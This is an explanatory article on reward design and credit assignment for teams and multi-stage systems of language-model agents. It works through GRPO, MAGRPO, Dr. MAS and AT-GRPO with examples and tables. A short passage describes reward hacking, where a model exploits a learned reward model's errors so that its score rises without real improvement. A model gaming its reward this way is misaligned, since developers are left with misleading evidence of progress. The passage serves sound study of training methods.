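# Reward design for teams and multi-stage systems of language-model agents

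## From scoring one answer to scoring a team

A language-model agent is a language model that receives instructions, writes text, and often calls tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code to work on a task. Many systems put several agents on the same task or pass the work through several stages. For example, one agent may draft a plan, another write the solution, and a third look for mistakes. Developers can improve such a system with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and then changes slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reward design means choosing what to score and how.

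The obvious way to reward a team, meaning several agents working on one task, is to score the finished result. This single score, called the team reward, doesn't show how much each agent, message or step contributed. Working that out is called credit assignment. Most methods for teams adapt a method for training one model on one answer, so this section starts with those single-model methods.

### How a reward changes a model

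A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time. A run is one complete attempt, from prompt to final result.

When the run ends, it receives a numerical reward. A reward of 0.7 is good on a task where the model usually gets 0.3, but poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, a reference point such as the model's average reward on that task, to get the advantage. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the advantage as the benefit of an action relative to what the model could expect by carrying on as usual from the same point.

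Then comes the update. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical parameters, often billions of them, and for any token in the run one can calculate which small change to the parameters would make that token more probable in that place. The training program multiplies this change by the advantage, adds up the results over many runs, and applies the total. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the oldest version of this rule, REINFORCE, as an average over sampled responses:

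(reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the response

The gradient is the "small change" of the previous paragraph. The altered model then produces new runs, and the cycle repeats. No one has to show the model a correct answer. It learns only from its own runs, so if it never gets a task right, there is nothing to reinforce.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. It gets a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The thermostat's task is easier than a language model's because it gets a reward at every step, while a language model usually gets one reward for a whole response.

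### Checked results and learned reward models

The reward can come from a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning models largely this way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a maths answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach in *Tulu 3*.

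Essays and advice have no reference answer to match, so developers score them with a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an output is. The training data often consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a person or another language model picking the better one (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model from 66,000 such pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled to cancel any preference for whichever came first.

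A reward model can score any text, but its score is only a prediction, and a model trained to maximize that score learns to exploit the prediction's errors. The result is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but performance on the intended task does not improve. DeepSeek saw this problem in large-scale runs and therefore kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training. The last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 mixed reasoning with general requests, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

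Checks exist only where someone can determine correctness objectively. DeepSeek, for example, left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was hard to determine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that even where checks exist, they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and a check on the answer alone still rewards it.

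### The GRPO advantage

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older and still common algorithm, gets the baseline from a critic, a model trained to predict the expected reward from a given point in a run. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Its task is also hard, because it has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right.

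Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), did away with the critic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward of those attempts as the baseline. The attempts form a sampling group. For each run in it,

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the sampling group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the sampling group

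Suppose four runs on one maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The first run gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the second gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. All together:

| Run | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

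(Software that uses the "sample" standard deviation, dividing by three rather than four inside the square root, gets ±0.87 instead. The signs are what matter.)

If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Such a sampling group has no effect on the reward part of the update, and the recipe in *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) filters it out.

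GRPO then gives every token in a run that run's advantage. If run 1 is 600 tokens long and includes a false start that the model later abandons, all 600 tokens still get +1. Run 2 may contain three correct lines before an arithmetic error, and those lines get −1 along with the error. The method still works because, over many runs, a useful line of reasoning appears more often in successes than in failures, so training raises its probability more often than it lowers it.

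The averaging can work well for single answers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, using 16 runs per question and rewarding only the final answer and its format. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls equal advantages for all tokens a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs.

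GRPO as Shao and colleagues describe it also limits how much training changes the model in two ways. Clipping, which PPO also uses, stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a set ratio in the direction of its advantage. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. Neither changes how credit is spread across a run.

### What "group" and "hierarchical" refer to

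The "group" in GRPO's name is the sampling group, a set of independent attempts at the same task. Elsewhere, "group" often means agents working together, for which "team" is the clearer word. The two are easy to confuse when training a team with GRPO. If a three-agent team attempts a problem four times, the team has three members and the sampling group has four, each a complete run of the team.

"Hierarchical" is worse, because it has three uses in this literature and they are largely independent of one another.

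"Hierarchical" can describe the parts of a task. A run divides into turns, a turn into segments and a segment into tokens, and a method may assign credit to any of these parts. It can also describe levels of learning. ArCHer, a 2024 method that Zhang covers, has two levels of learning but only one agent. It trains a critic to value whole turns, then uses those values to train the token-by-token behaviour within each turn. Finally, "hierarchical" can describe a chain of command. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, starts sub-agents and combines their results, and in some systems the sub-agents can start their own sub-agents.

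An orchestrator with two helpers is hierarchical in the chain-of-command sense even if nobody trains it, so the word "hierarchical" in a method's name is a poor guide to what the method does.

### A team as a sequence of decision points

Like a single model's run, a team's run starts with a task and ends with a reward, but several agents write what comes between. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as a sequence of decision points. At each one, a single role reads the part of the record so far that a fixed rule selects, then adds one whole message to the record. After the last message, the final output is scored.

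In their notation, the role at decision point *u* reads a context *h* and writes a message *a*. A run is a series of these context-message pairs, from *u* = 1 to *K*, followed by one reward *R*. This notation covers parallel branches and loops that continue until some agent stops them, as well as simple chains, because the choice of who acts next is also an entry in the record.

Treating a whole message as one decision keeps the number of decisions low. The workflows that Chen and colleagues tested had between 2 and 10 decision points, while a single message can contain hundreds of tokens. In this description, one agent affects another only through what later agents read, so even a good plan cannot change the result if it never reaches a later agent's context.

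Consider a team of three agents, which will serve as a running example. The planner reads the problem and writes a plan. The solver reads the problem and the plan and writes a solution. The checker reads the problem and the solution, corrects any mistakes it finds and hands in the answer. One pass through the team has three decision points. (Chen and colleagues used a similar real team, with a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier.)

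A designer could attach a reward to this team in quite a few places. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists eight units that can carry a reward or a share of the credit, from the coarsest to the finest:

| Unit | What the reward applies to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The result of the whole run | Whether the submitted answer is correct |
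| Orchestrator | A decision about which agents to start or what to give them | Whether to start a checker, if an orchestrator makes that choice |
| Role | A type of job, whichever agent does it | All checking, if the team has two checkers |
| Agent | One particular agent's contribution | The work of one of those two checkers |
| Turn | One agent's go, including any tools it uses | The solver's attempt, with the code it ran along the way |
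| Message | One text that passes to other agents | The plan |
| Tool call | One use of a tool | One execution of the solver's code |
| Token | A word or piece of a word | One digit in the solution |

Researchers have studied some units on this list more than others. Zhang tagged 84 works, current to May 2026, by the finest unit that carries a signal. That unit was the agent in 23 works, the role in 10, the orchestrator in 8, the turn in 5 and the message in 2. The remaining 36, which include benchmarks and older background papers, had no such tag. Some of the systems in these works are much larger than the example, with trained orchestrators that can start up to a hundred sub-agents.

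Suppose combinations of the planner, solver and checker have the following success rates. The numbers are invented, but one could measure such rates by running each combination many times.

| Agents present | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Planner, solver and checker | 80% |
| Planner and solver | 60% |
| Solver and checker | 50% |
| Solver alone | 40% |
| Any team without the solver | 0% |

We now train the full team with GRPO, using four runs per problem and a team reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If every problem is equally hard, all four runs succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power) and contribute nothing to the update. With 16 runs per problem, all would succeed only about 3% of the time, but training would require four times as many runs. Another 41% of the time, three of the four runs succeed and one fails. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard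 deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Every token in the failed run gets −1.73, including those in the plan, the solution and the checker's corrections, even if the plan was excellent and the solver did not use it.

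## Why one score for a team says little about its members

If the planner, solver and checker all receive the full team reward, they share a goal, and none can gain at the team's expense. But the planner's reward varies mostly for reasons unrelated to the plan, so a good plan can still be penalized.

### Good incentives and a noisy signal

Wolpert and Tumer worked at NASA on large collections of learning programs. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), they asked what reward each program should get so that the whole collection does well. They set two requirements for that reward, treating incentives and noise as separate problems.

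A reward is *factored* if it ranks an agent's possible actions in the same order as the team reward does when everyone else's actions are fixed. A reward has low *opacity* if it depends mainly on what the agent itself does. Wolpert and Tumer measure opacity by comparing how much the reward changes when teammates act differently with how much it changes when the agent does. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the variance of the reward when the agent's action is fixed and its teammates' actions vary.

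Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The team reward is factored by definition. Rewarding the planner for each word it writes has no opacity, since no other agent affects the length of the plan, but it gives long bad plans a higher score than short good ones. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which tie an employee's pay to the company's results. Options usually work better in small companies, because employees in a large one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price. An employee who does nothing also gets the same gain as everyone else, which is the free-riding problem.

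*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Wolpert and Tumer, tested this on 60 simulated agents. Every week each agent chose which nights to go to a bar. An evening scored poorly if too few or too many agents came, and the team reward was the sum of the scores for all seven evenings. The number of nights each agent went out was fixed within each version of the game and ranged from one to six across versions. The team reward performed poorly in every version, even though it was factored. The best alternative gave each agent the team reward minus an estimate of what the team would have scored if that agent had acted in an average way, and it performed well in every version.

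Such a subtraction keeps the reward factored because the agent's action can't affect the amount subtracted, so the reward for each of its options shifts by the same amount. Much later work on credit assignment is about choosing what to subtract.

### How the noise grows with the team

In the simplest case, the team reward *R* is a sum of *K* independent contributions, one per agent, each with variance σ². One agent's contribution varies together with *R* only through itself, so their covariance is σ². Variances of independent quantities add up, which gives *R* a variance of *K*σ² and a standard deviation of σ√*K*. The correlation between one contribution and the team reward is therefore

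σ² / (σ × σ√*K*) = 1/√*K*

A correlation measured over *n* runs is typically off by about 1/√*n*, so it takes about 4*K* runs for the true correlation to be twice that error.

| Agents | Correlation with the team reward | One agent's share of the variance | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 16 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 6% | 64 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% | 400 |

The noise in each agent's training update also grows with the team. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of one agent's gradient into a part from its own exploration and a part from its teammates. The second part is proportional to the number of teammates, so larger teams need more runs per update to keep the error constant. They reduce the noise by adding a second signal from an engineering model, for example one that gives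 the ideal load on each server in a data centre. Training then converged within 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents, but nobody has an equivalent model for a good plan or a good essay.

Large teams would learn slowly from a shared reward even without any randomness. Bagnell and Ng prove this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), using a game in which each of *n* agents has one right action and one wrong action, and the team reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. Each trial gives one of only *n* + 1 possible rewards, so *m* trials can produce at most (*n* + 1)^*m* reward sequences, and the learner can end up with at most that many different policies. But there are 2^*n* possible combinations of right actions, and after too few trials most of them are not close to any policy the learner could reach. To get close to the best policy,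 the learner needs at least roughly 0.32*n* / log(*n* + 1) trials.

Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day. The formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days. Their own figure of roughly 100,000 days leaves out the constant and the logarithm. A pass/fail reward would carry even less information per trial, because it has two possible values instead of *n* + 1.

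If each agent's own reward is visible and each agent directly influences only a few neighbours, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In a second test, on a simulated network where computers fail more often when their neighbours do, learning from each machine's own reward was much faster than learning from the total, because individual rewards had less noise. But unlike the total, individual rewards were not sure to be factored, so learning from them was not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network.

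A task is harder than the additive one if the team succeeds only when every agent makes the right one of two choices. Three agents choosing at random succeed on average once in 8 runs, and ten agents once in 1,024. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative task with two actions per agent, where the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

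Deshmukh and colleagues tested how much noise from teammates matters at different team sizes, using a simulated game where agents take turns choosing one of four actions. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. With two agents, giving everyone the shared reward had the lowest regret of the four methods they compared, 0.116. Their own method, COSAC, which estimates a separate contribution for each agent, had a regret of 0.125. With four agents the two methods were practically level. With ten, the shared reward had a regret of 0.125 and COSAC 0.102. So noise from teammates may not justify a more complicated method for a team of two to four, at least in a game this simple, but it is much harder to ignore with dozens of sub-agents.

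Language-model teams also have noise that the 1/√*K* formula leaves out. In the running example, the full team succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose half of the planner's plans are good and lead to success 85% of the time, while the rest lead to success 75% of the time. The correlation between a good plan and success is then 0.125, far below the 0.58 that the formula gives for three agents. Detecting the difference between good plans and the rest would take about 256 runs. Training can collect that evidence across many problems, but only if what makes a plan good on one problem also makes plans good on others.

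### Why the record doesn't settle it

A team of language models leaves a written record of almost everything it does. Zhang's survey of credit assignment contains a short proof that it can be impossible to work out from this record which messages helped, even with unlimited runs.

The proof uses a hidden coin flip. For a concrete example, suppose an agent can either refresh a cached file or leave it alone. It refreshes the file exactly when a status light is on, which is half the time. The logging software doesn't save the light's state, and every run succeeds. The log therefore has the same text before every decision, a refresh in half the runs, and a reward of 1 in all of them.

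Two different worlds could have produced that record:

| Light | What the agent did | Result | Other choice, world A | Other choice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Refreshed the file | Success | Failure | Success |
| Off | Left it alone | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, refreshing always works, while leaving the file alone fails whenever the light is on, which is half the time. Refreshing therefore raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, so it is worth +1/2. In world B, the outcomes of the two actions are swapped, so refreshing is worth −1/2. The text, actions and rewards are identical in both worlds, so no method that uses only those can determine whether refreshing helps or hurts.

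The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. The proof relies on something outside the record that affects both the action and the outcome. It is easy to find candidates, such as the parts of a database that a query didn't return, a web page that has changed since the last visit, or another agent's private reasoning. Of 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only 10 had a mechanism that explicitly addressed missing information of this kind.

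If an agent acts only on text in the record, no unrecorded signal influences its actions, and past runs could in principle be enough to estimate its contribution to the team's score. This would require runs in which the agent read the same text and responded differently. Such runs are rare after the first message, because two runs almost never contain exactly the same plan. An orchestrator's choice to start a sub-agent has the same problem, since each run shows only the option the orchestrator chose.

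The way out is to go back and try both. Zhang's companion result says that if one restores the exact state before a decision, runs the actual action and an alternative from there, and treats both branches identically afterwards, then the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect:

credit = average of (reward after the actual action − reward after the alternative), both from the same restored state

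In the cached-file example, we would go back to a moment when the light was on and leave the file alone. The run fails in world A and succeeds in world B.

When a method re-runs a team from a saved point, the answer holds only for the chosen alternative and for the agents that carry on afterwards. A plan may look valuable compared with an empty message but worthless compared with another decent plan, and it may help one solver but confuse another. The method also has to restore the state, which is difficult because feeding a model the same text again doesn't necessarily recreate its internal state and doesn't reset a database or a website. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ.

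Restoring the state does not get rid of the noise either. If one plan succeeds 85% of the time and another 75%, telling them apart by running both from the same starting point takes about 126 pairs, or 252 runs, which is hardly better than the 256 above. The planner acts first, so there are no earlier messages to hold constant, and the solver and checker still add randomness to every run. Restoring the state helps more with the checker's correction, because the plan and the solution stay fixed.

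### Unequal agents that affect one another

The 1/√*K* formula assumes that all agents matter equally. In practice, most decisions in a long run are routine and a few are decisive. Suppose that in a team of four, one agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 3 and the others' contributions each have a standard deviation of 1. The important agent's contribution then has a correlation of 0.87 with the team reward, and the correlation for each of the others is 0.29, down from 0.5 when all four matter equally. It therefore takes about 48 runs instead of 16 to find out whether one of those three is improving.

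It would help to know in advance which decisions matter. CARL, a method covered in Zhang's survey, concentrates on the decisions where the model is most uncertain and matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. Zhang points out that uncertainty is a stand-in for importance. A model can be unsure about something trivial and confident when making a serious mistake.

The agents also change during training. If the planner learns to write shorter plans, the solver's earlier runs show how well it did with longer ones. This can happen within a single update, because some methods train the agents one after another on the same batch of runs. The usual correction reweights each run by how likely the updated agents are to produce it. The agents' weights are multiplied together, which compounds their noise. In the simulated game of Deshmukh and colleagues, the regret of a method with this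 correction rose from 0.119 with two agents to 0.253 with ten. Wolpert and Tumer's agents handled changing teammates more simply, by giving more weight to recent experience.

Agents that act in sequence are also hard to score individually, because an early message, such as a plan, affects the result mainly through the agents that read it. Deshmukh and colleagues separated an action's direct effect from its effect through later agents, then tested leaving out the second part. This did no harm when later agents depended little on earlier choices, but the full version learned better when they depended heavily on them.

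Sometimes a team's reward can't be split into separate contributions from each agent. Deshmukh and colleagues built a game in which two agents each choose one of four numbered actions. The team gets +1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. If the other agent chooses at random, every action earns 0 on average, so none looks better than the rest. A model that gave each agent its own score explained 18% of the variation in reward on new runs. Adding a score for every pair of actions raised that to 64%. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents and actions, and language-model agents have far more than four possible actions.

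### Learning the team reward from comparisons

All of this assumes that the team reward is correct. For a team that writes essays or gives advice, it would normally come from a reward model, trained on people's choices between two complete team runs. The standard preference model assigns a reward to every step, adds up the rewards in each run, and predicts the choice from the totals:

probability of preferring run 1 = exp(total 1) / (exp(total 1) + exp(total 2))

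Only the difference between the totals matters. If one reward model gives a plan 3 points, the solution 1 and the correction 0, and another gives them 1, 3 and 0, both totals are 4. The two models therefore make the same prediction for that run, but they would train the planner and the solver very differently.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a point to every plan's score and subtracting one from every solution's score leaves the totals unchanged and doesn't affect training that compares plans only with other plans. The rest can be resolved only if the parts of the team vary separately in the data. If careful planners always appear with careful solvers, no number of comparisons will show which of them made the runs better. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) makes this a formal condition. Its method estimates rewards from differences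 between runs, so those differences must cover every feature that might affect the reward. The data must separately cover how actions lead from one situation to the next.

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show which runs people should compare when agents learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. For a single agent, data that cover the best behaviour are enough. They prove that for several agents, covering the equilibrium is not enough. The data are sufficient if they also cover every case where one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others stick to it.

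To know that the solver couldn't do better, one has to see what happens when it works differently while the planner and checker carry on as before. If each of the three agents had ten possible ways of working, there would be 1,000 combinations, but checking an equilibrium would require only 28, the equilibrium itself and the 27 in which one agent departs from it. However, a team that passes this check can still do badly if the only improvement requires two agents to change at the same time.

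The guarantee also assumes that rewards follow a simple linear formula, and the algorithm in the proof is too slow to use. Zhang and colleagues tested a practical substitute in small simulated games, such as the cooking game Overcooked, rather than with teams of language models. Adding trivial runs to a set of expert ones significantly improved the results, which suggests that a dataset of only a team's best work would be poor training data for a reward model.

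Even with good data, the learned rewards were "sparse and spiky", and the model could put all the reward on the last step. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by penalizing large differences in reward between neighbouring steps. This improved training, but the smoother rewards come partly from the penalty, and the people who compared the runs did not judge individual steps.

Most research on credit assignment avoids the problem by using tasks with a checkable result. Deshmukh and colleagues, for example, trained language-model teams on multiple-choice science questions and on Python tasks, where the reward was the fraction of tests that the final program passed. It is hard to say exactly how common such tasks are in team training. Zhang's survey labels 10 of its 84 works as using a shared reward and 15 as using a hybrid one, but a shared reward can come from an answer key or from a reward model.

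Most of the credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey assume a reward for task success, and Zhang describes credit under learned or uncertain rewards as "largely unsolved". If the score for an essay is itself a guess, dividing it among a planner, a writer and an editor carries over the errors in that guess. Zhang suggests giving credit less weight where the reward model is less confident, but presents this as a research direction, not a tested method.

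## Giving every agent the same score

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the full team score. Training then relies on many runs to separate useful messages from useless ones.

### One advantage for the whole team

MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization) applies this idea to GRPO. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on pairs of agents. With four runs per task, training works like this:

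1. Both agents receive the task, each with its own instructions, and each writes four responses without seeing the other's.
2. The training program pairs the responses, first with first, second with second and so on, which makes four joint runs.
3. Each joint run gets one team reward. If the task has more turns, the agents read feedback, respond again and get another reward.
4. For each turn, the program adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the run. The advantage is this sum minus the average sum across the four runs.
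5. Each agent's parameters change in proportion to that advantage, using the gradient of the agent's own response.

If four one-turn runs score 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.3. Both agents get +0.3 for the first run, regardless of whose work raised the score. Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, use clipping, or penalize drift from a reference copy of the model. Zhang's survey describes MAGRPO's advantages as computed per agent, but the published formula has one advantage for each turn of each joint run.

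In the first writing task, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, summarized Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. The team reward combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. On a normalized scale, the trained pair scored 94.5%, the same pair without training scored 23.2%, and a single untrained Qwen3-4B scored 36.7%. The trained pair took 2.1 seconds per task, while the single model took 6.6 seconds.

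In the second writing task, the pair expanded the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction and scored 93.1%. An untrained pair scored 59.6% when the agents worked in parallel and 87.7% when one could read the other's text first.

So two agents that can't see each other's work can learn to match length and style from a shared score. This doesn't show that the summaries got better, because nothing in the reward checked their accuracy. Most of the gain on the Reddit posts came from the length component, which rose from 25.9% to 98.7%. Liu and colleagues also didn't report results for one model trained alone on the same writing reward.

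The coding experiments used a more objective measure. One copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, again without communicating. The reward had levels. Both functions had to exist, and then the code had to be valid Python. The next level depended on the share of tests passed, and the last was a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. Some problems in the standard HumanEval benchmark are too simple to split, so Liu and colleagues also built CoopHumanEval, a set of problems that two agents can usefully divide.

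| System | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval | Cooperation score, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8% | 63.4% | – | – |
| Single 7B model, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% | 84.9% | 86.3% |

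Training clearly improved the pair. The one-turn pair scored lower than a fine-tuned single model of roughly the same total size on HumanEval, but higher on the problems chosen for cooperation. The multi-turn pair scored higher than the single model on both, but it also received error reports from running its code.

None of these experiments tests whether dividing the reward would have worked better, although later work on methods such as COSAC makes that comparison, using MAGRPO as a baseline. MAGRPO's averages over complete runs are also noisy, which *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* gives as the reason to train collaborating models with critics instead.

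### When one baseline doesn't fit every agent

Agents that share a reward can still have different average rewards, because they don't all act equally often. Suppose an orchestrator attempts a task eight times, calling specialist A in four runs and specialist B in the other four:

| Specialist | Team reward | Advantage, common baseline | Advantage, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.97 | 0 |
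| A | 1.0 | +1.23 | +1.41 |
| A | 0.8 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| A | 0.9 | +0.97 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.58 | +1.34 |
| B | 0 | −1.36 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.84 | +0.45 |

The common mean is 0.525, so even A's worst message gets a positive advantage and even B's best gets a negative one. Over enough runs this constant offset cancels out, since a model can't make all its possible messages more likely at once. But with only four runs, A's model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it wrote in them. The last column uses each agent's own mean, 0.9 for A and 0.15 for B, which separates its better messages from its worse ones. The orchestrator acts in all eight runs, so its own baseline is still 0.525 and it still learns to prefer A.

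*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this remedy. It calculates each agent's mean over messages rather than runs, so a run in which the search agent acts three times counts three times in that agent's mean. If long searches tend to end in failure, the search agent has a lower mean than an answering agent that writes once per run, even though both take part in every run.

Their derivation concerns the size of the updates. Call the mean and standard deviation of all runs μ and σ, and those for agent *k*'s messages μₖ and σₖ. Let *z* be the gradient that makes a message more likely. With a common baseline, a message contributes *g* = *z*(*R* − μ)/σ to the update. Squaring this and averaging over the agent's messages gives

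average of ‖*g*‖² = average of ‖*z*‖² × (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ² + Δₖ

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, and Δₖ is that covariance. Feng and colleagues expect it to be small, since a pass/fail result has little to do with the length of a message's gradient. The rest follows from writing *R* − μ as (*R* − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ), because the cross term averages to zero. Updates grow when an agent's rewards are far from the common mean or unusually spread out. Replacing μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ makes the fraction exactly 1:

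advantage for agent *k* = (*R* − μₖ) / σₖ

The fraction cannot grow without limit within one sampling group, although Feng and colleagues also describe that case. Among *N* runs, no reward can be more than √(*N* − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the fraction is at most *N* − 1. That limit is 7 in their maths experiments and 4 in their search experiments, so in search the fraction can at most double the typical size of an update. The formula therefore explains moderately oversized updates, but if a training run diverges, something else must be compounding them.

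The correction also makes no difference to some teams. The planner, solver and checker of the running example each write one message per run, so their means and standard deviations are the same as those of the runs, and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO. An agent that acts in only one run of a sampling group gets an advantage of zero, because its reward is its own mean. (Zhang's survey places the normalization within each run. That would make every advantage zero.)

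For maths, Feng and colleagues used a solver and a verifier that could send the solution back. For search, a verifier decided whether the team had enough information, then called either a search agent or an answering agent. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for invalid actions. The table gives accuracy averaged over several benchmarks and 16 attempts per question.

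| Task and model | Single agent, GRPO | Agents share one model, GRPO → Dr. MAS | Separate models, GRPO → Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

The method improved the average in all eight comparisons, mostly by two to four points. The gain was much larger for search with separate 7B models, because GRPO failed there. The search agent's gradient norm rose above 80, the calculation then broke down, and the team stopped calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues report a 15.2% relative improvement for search, but without this setting it would be about 5%. In the same setting, giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1, giving each its own standard deviation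 instead raised it to 42.9, and doing both raised it to 43.8.

Feng and colleagues say that their method does not solve credit assignment across agents and turns. An agent with its own baseline still receives the whole team's reward.

### Comparing messages that answer the same prompt

Separate baselines still mix different situations. One solver may work from a good plan and another from a poor one, so the difference in their rewards partly reflects the plans. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's comparison is fair only when all responses answer the same prompt. A team's complete runs rarely meet that condition after the first turn, because later prompts include what teammates wrote.

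Their method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), samples at each decision point instead. On its turn, the coder writes four candidate programs from the same context. The training program scores all four, compares them with one another, and lets the team continue from the best. The next agent then writes four candidates. With *K* candidates, *N* agents and *T* turns, this takes *K* × *N* × *T* messages, the same number as *K* complete runs of the team.

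AT-GRPO has to score every candidate immediately. The score is the team reward at that turn plus a local reward for the agent's own job. A coder's local reward is the share of tests its program passes, and a tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. A plan whose benefit appears three turns later is harder to score this way. Because training continues from the best of four candidates, agents also train on better messages from their teammates than they will usually get after training, and have less practice at recovering from poor ones.

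In time, Zhao and colleagues put the upper limit at *N* × *T* times the training cost of a one-agent, one-turn system. On coding tasks with two agents, the measured cost was lower: a cycle took about 8 minutes of sampling and 2 of training, compared with 4 and 1 for a single agent. These are the results with Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO, separate models |
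|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (routes through a grid) | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS (coding) | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
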